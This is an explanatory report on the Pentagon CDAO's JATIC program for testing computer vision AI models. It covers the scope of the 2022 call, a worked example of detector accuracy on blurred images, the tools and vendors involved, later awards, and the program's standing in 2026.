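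The CDAO described JATIC as a suite for "comprehensive AI model T&E", but the call was much narrower. It covered only software for testing two kinds of computer vision model. An image classifier names what a picture shows, such as a truck or a helicopter. An object detector also locates each object, usually by drawing a box around it. The CDAO acknowledged gaps in other areas of testing and put these outside the call:

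- models for anything other than vision, including natural language processing (the field that covers language models) and autonomous agents
- tests of a model inside a larger system, with its human users or in operations
- monitoring of models "at the edge", meaning on equipment in the field, such as a drone's onboard computer
- modeling and simulation environments

The office left all of this to "other programs or in future years of the JATIC program."

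A trade report published a week later misstated JATIC's scope. Bennet (2022) wrote that JATIC's goal was to "address out-of-scope testing issues" such as natural language processing, systems integration and performance monitoring. The CDAO had told vendors to leave those subjects out. JATIC might take up some of them later, but the office had not committed to doing so. Bennet also described the call as a search for AI that could detect objects, when the CDAO wanted software to test such AI.

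### Reasons for starting with images

The CDAO has publicly explained only part of this choice. In its February 2024 briefing, it gave two reasons for limiting JATIC to model testing. One was that the tools would apply to many missions and systems. Software that measures a detector's accuracy works equally well for a detector on a ship or an aircraft, whereas a test of a drone's control station may be useful only for that station. The other was a fragment on a slide, "Required domain knowledge for further stages of testing". This probably means that later stages require knowledge of a particular mission, which a central software program would not have, but it could also mean that testing the model gives later testers knowledge they need.

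The same slide lists classification and object detection as the "initial focus" within model testing but gives no reason. The inherited software may be one. All four tools that Elliott had presented in August 2022 could work with images or video, so the CDAO could expect useful prototypes sooner in vision than in a field where it had less to build on.

Project Maven, the Pentagon's 2017 effort to apply AI to drone video, suggests another possible reason. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, recalled that intelligence analysts at the time typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone feeds. Maven's engineers thought that object detection models could search the feeds and alert analysts when objects of interest appeared. By 2022 the department had five years of experience with such models. But Pinelis's team at Maven had also tested language models, so Maven's history alone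 would not have ruled out starting with language. Stanley, who heads the CDAO, did not mention JATIC, and no document found so far connects Maven to the choice of computer vision.

Vision models are also easier to score than language models. Once a person has marked the trucks in a photograph, a computer can check any detector against those marks, while two very different summaries of a report may both be good. And language models were less prominent when the CDAO wrote the call, which came out nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

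### A detector on clean and blurred images

For example, suppose a set of aerial photographs contains 100 trucks, and a person has drawn a box around each one. The detector draws its own boxes, and the tester needs a rule for deciding which of them are correct. Testers usually compare two boxes by their intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. The tester might require a ratio of at least 0.5.

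If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset horizontally by 2 pixels, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the ratio is 0.67 and the detection counts. If they are offset by 4 pixels, they share 60 and cover 140, so the ratio is 0.43. The tester then records a missed truck and a false alarm, even though the detector's box was in roughly the right place.

The tester runs the detector on the original photographs, blurs them and runs it again:

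| | Clean images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes the detector drew | 95 | 80 |
| Correct boxes | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 5 | 20 |
| Trucks missed | 10 | 40 |
| Recall (share of trucks found) | 90% | 60% |
| Precision (share of boxes that are correct) | 95% | 75% |

Suppose a competing detector finds 85% of the trucks in clean images and 80% in blurred ones. It does worse on the ordinary test but may be the better choice for an unsteady camera. If *p* is the share of trucks that appear in blurred images, the first detector finds 90 − 30*p* percent of all trucks and the second finds 85 − 5*p* percent, so the second finds more when *p* is above 0.2. The software can produce all four recall figures, but someone who knows the camera and the mission has to supply *p*.

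MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Torchvision Object Detection Example* (2024) includes code for a test of this form. It uses MAITE, JATIC's common interface, to run a widely available detector on ordinary photographs and then on the same photographs with random noise added. The score is mean average precision, which accounts for the detector's confidence in each box. Requiring higher confidence usually reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more objects. Average precision summarizes that trade-off for one category of object, and mean average precision is the average across categories.

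The noise caused some errors. The tutorial uses only four photographs, which is enough to teach users the software but far too few to judge a detector. It also shows that, even with a common interface, users still have to write a short piece of code around each outside component, for example to convert boxes stored as a corner, a width and a height into pairs of opposite corners.

### From the model to the complete system

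A complete system can perform worse than its model. Other software may compress the video before the detector receives it, or an alert may arrive after the truck has gone. An operator who has just dismissed twenty false alarms may dismiss a correct one. Stanley told Congress that even the best vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow" in which analysts switch between eight disconnected screens.

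The system can also perform better. In the example, the first detector misses 40% of trucks in blurred images. If it had three chances to find the same truck in a video, and its errors were independent, it would miss all three times in only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of cases. But neighboring frames tend to have the same blur and viewing angle, so the errors would not be independent and the true figure would be between 6.4% and 40%. To find out, testers would have to run the whole system on video and then watch operators use it. The 2022 call excluded these later stages of testing.

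### The vendors and their tools

Some JATIC tools were ready for outsiders by the following autumn. On October 23, MITRE (2023) advertised a project inviting teams of two to four graduate students to try them. Students could test their own vision models or evaluate the tools' usability, consistency and fit with other software. MITRE did not require US citizenship, which suggests that these tools were not especially sensitive.

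The fullest public list comes from the CDAO's February 2024 briefing, which names eleven tools from seven developers:

| Developer | Tools | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Attack models and test defenses |
| Two Six Technologies | Armory | Evaluate attacks on a large scale |
| Kitware | XAITK; Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) | Map the parts of an image that influenced a model; imitate the effects of real sensors |
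| MIT | JATIC toolbox; rAI Toolbox | Provide common definitions for the other tools; alter data to test robustness |
| ARiA | Dataset analysis library | Measure similarity, drift and complexity in data sets |
| MORSE Corp | Terminus; RealLabel; Gradient | Divide up data; find labeling errors; produce reports in PowerPoint |
| Quansight | Nebari | Provide a shared platform for data science |

The list includes Armory and XAITK, the two DARPA tools from Elliott's 2022 briefing, but not Themis or VORTEX. MORSE, which developed Themis, did supply three of the listed tools. The JATIC toolbox was probably an early form of MAITE, since its description is nearly the same. The CDAO marked five of the eleven tools as existing open-source software, so much of the early program consisted of adapting existing tools. No public list of the companies that won work through the 2022 call has turned up, and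 the briefing does not name them.

Several of the tools examine data rather than models, because flaws in the data can make test results misleading. Consecutive frames of drone video are nearly identical, so if a developer divides them at random between training and test sets, the detector may be tested on scenes almost identical to those it trained on. A small category, such as night images, may also end up almost entirely in one set, which Terminus is meant to prevent. The CDAO had learned from supporting other programs' tests that developers would "almost certainly get it wrong the first time", and it advised them to save some data for later.

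MetroStar, a technology contractor not on the list, also worked on JATIC. MetroStar's *Integrating AI Into Government Agencies* describes its work on a platform for storing data and models, running tests and displaying results. The company says JATIC's product areas include simulating rain and snow, testing attacks that someone could carry out physically, and recording results in standard reports. It is unclear which of these became finished products.

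MetroStar, a contractor, wrote bluntly of the early program, "There were no users or demand for JATIC products". Many of the products were also hard to obtain or did not work together. This seems to conflict with the CDAO's survey, which found widespread interest in shared test infrastructure, unless programs liked the general idea more than the software on offer. MetroStar reported that demand later grew and that major defense AI programs became interested. The company had a reason to make the starting point look bad because it was describing its own success, and its page gives no date and does not name those programs.

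### Demonstrations, releases and a second award

The CDAO's sixteen-minute demonstration, recorded in April 2024, used VisDrone, a public collection of drone images and video. Payne's *JATIC Capability Demonstration* (2025) describes the test as "operationally realistic". VisDrone's viewing angle is closer to military use than an ordinary photograph's, but the collection mostly shows everyday scenes with pedestrians, cars and bicycles. Good results on it would not establish that a detector could find camouflaged vehicles or handle images from a military sensor. The CDAO did not post the video until February 28, 2025, and described some of the tools as still in development.

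In the abstract of their June 2024 conference overview, Elliot and Mehmood promised lessons from testing critical AI systems, including how to measure changes in data, test AI that connects to older systems and keep testing over time. The talk went beyond JATIC's scope, because connecting AI to older systems is a systems integration problem.

JATIC's developers have released much of their work to the public. MIT Lincoln Laboratory distributes MAITE through the standard public catalog of Python software, so anyone can install it with one command. Kitware has made XAITK and NRTK open source, as well as trame, which it uses to build interactive versions of the other two. The CDAO did not mark NRTK as existing open-source software in February 2024. Open release lets a vendor run the same tests as its military customer before delivering a model. The vendor could also tune its model to do well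 on those tests, so the customer would still need private test data.

Kitware also provides the only public figure found so far for a JATIC award. After completing the program's first phase, the company received a one-year, $2.2 million award for a second phase. The award came through an agreement under Tradewind, the Pentagon's set of fast contracting routes for AI and data technology. Kitware's page is undated, and the figure covers one vendor for one year, so it is a poor basis for estimating the program's total cost.

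The award pays for maintenance as well as new development. Kitware planned to combine its two toolkits so that a tester could use NRTK to find the conditions under which a detector fails and XAITK to investigate why. In the truck example, a saliency map might show that the detector relied on the outline of the wheels, which blur removes. In the second phase, MetroStar aimed to get its platform approved at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security rating for cloud systems that handle sensitive but unclassified information. Programs with such data could not use the platform without that approval.

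### JATIC in 2026

In August 2025, after these awards, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The office had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. Some analysts warned that the change could sideline the department's AI work, but Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said it let the office move faster, as reported in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

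JATIC continued after the move. In July 2026, CDAO's *Analytic Tools* still described it in the present tense as a program that develops software for testing AI models, intended for defense programs, research laboratories, companies and universities. The description no longer limited JATIC to computer vision, but it didn't mention language models. Stanley's May 2026 testimony did not name JATIC, but this is weak evidence of the program's standing, since the testimony was mainly about current operations and CDAO's largest projects.

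The software still concentrates on vision. The company OpenTeams maintains Checkmaite, a program that lets analysts run tests through a visual interface and was originally built to bring all the JATIC tools together. OpenTeams wrote that the project "has since expanded focus", but as of May 2026 it still described Checkmaite as a tool for image classification and object detection.

Nothing found so far shows that JATIC has extended its tools to language models. MAITE could probably accommodate them, since MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed its components to handle different types of input and output for different tasks. A programmer could define text as the input and a written answer as the output. Defining a metric would be harder, because a written answer has no equivalent of the box that marks a truck in an image.

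The CDAO has paid for work on language models outside JATIC. In February 2024 it gave Scale AI a one-year contract to develop ways of testing these models for military use, including specialized sets of test questions (DefenseScoop, 2024). The fiscal 2025 budget plans that Martin summarized put benchmarks for language models under an item for testing guidance, which also covered frameworks for systems integration and operational testing. Another program, COBRRA, would monitor models in active use and supply lightweight software for equipment in the field. The CDAO was therefore assigning several subjects it had excluded in 2022 to other programs, as it had said in the call it might.

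In early 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also asked companies for a common test harness that could assess "any AI system". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* describes the project, MYSTIC DEPOT, which was to cover attacks through written prompts, continuous monitoring, teams of people and AI, and simulated network failures. Officials intended to use the harness in multiple programs and on classified networks. The article does not mention JATIC, and it is unclear whether the new harness will incorporate JATIC's tools, compete with them or leave vision testing to them.
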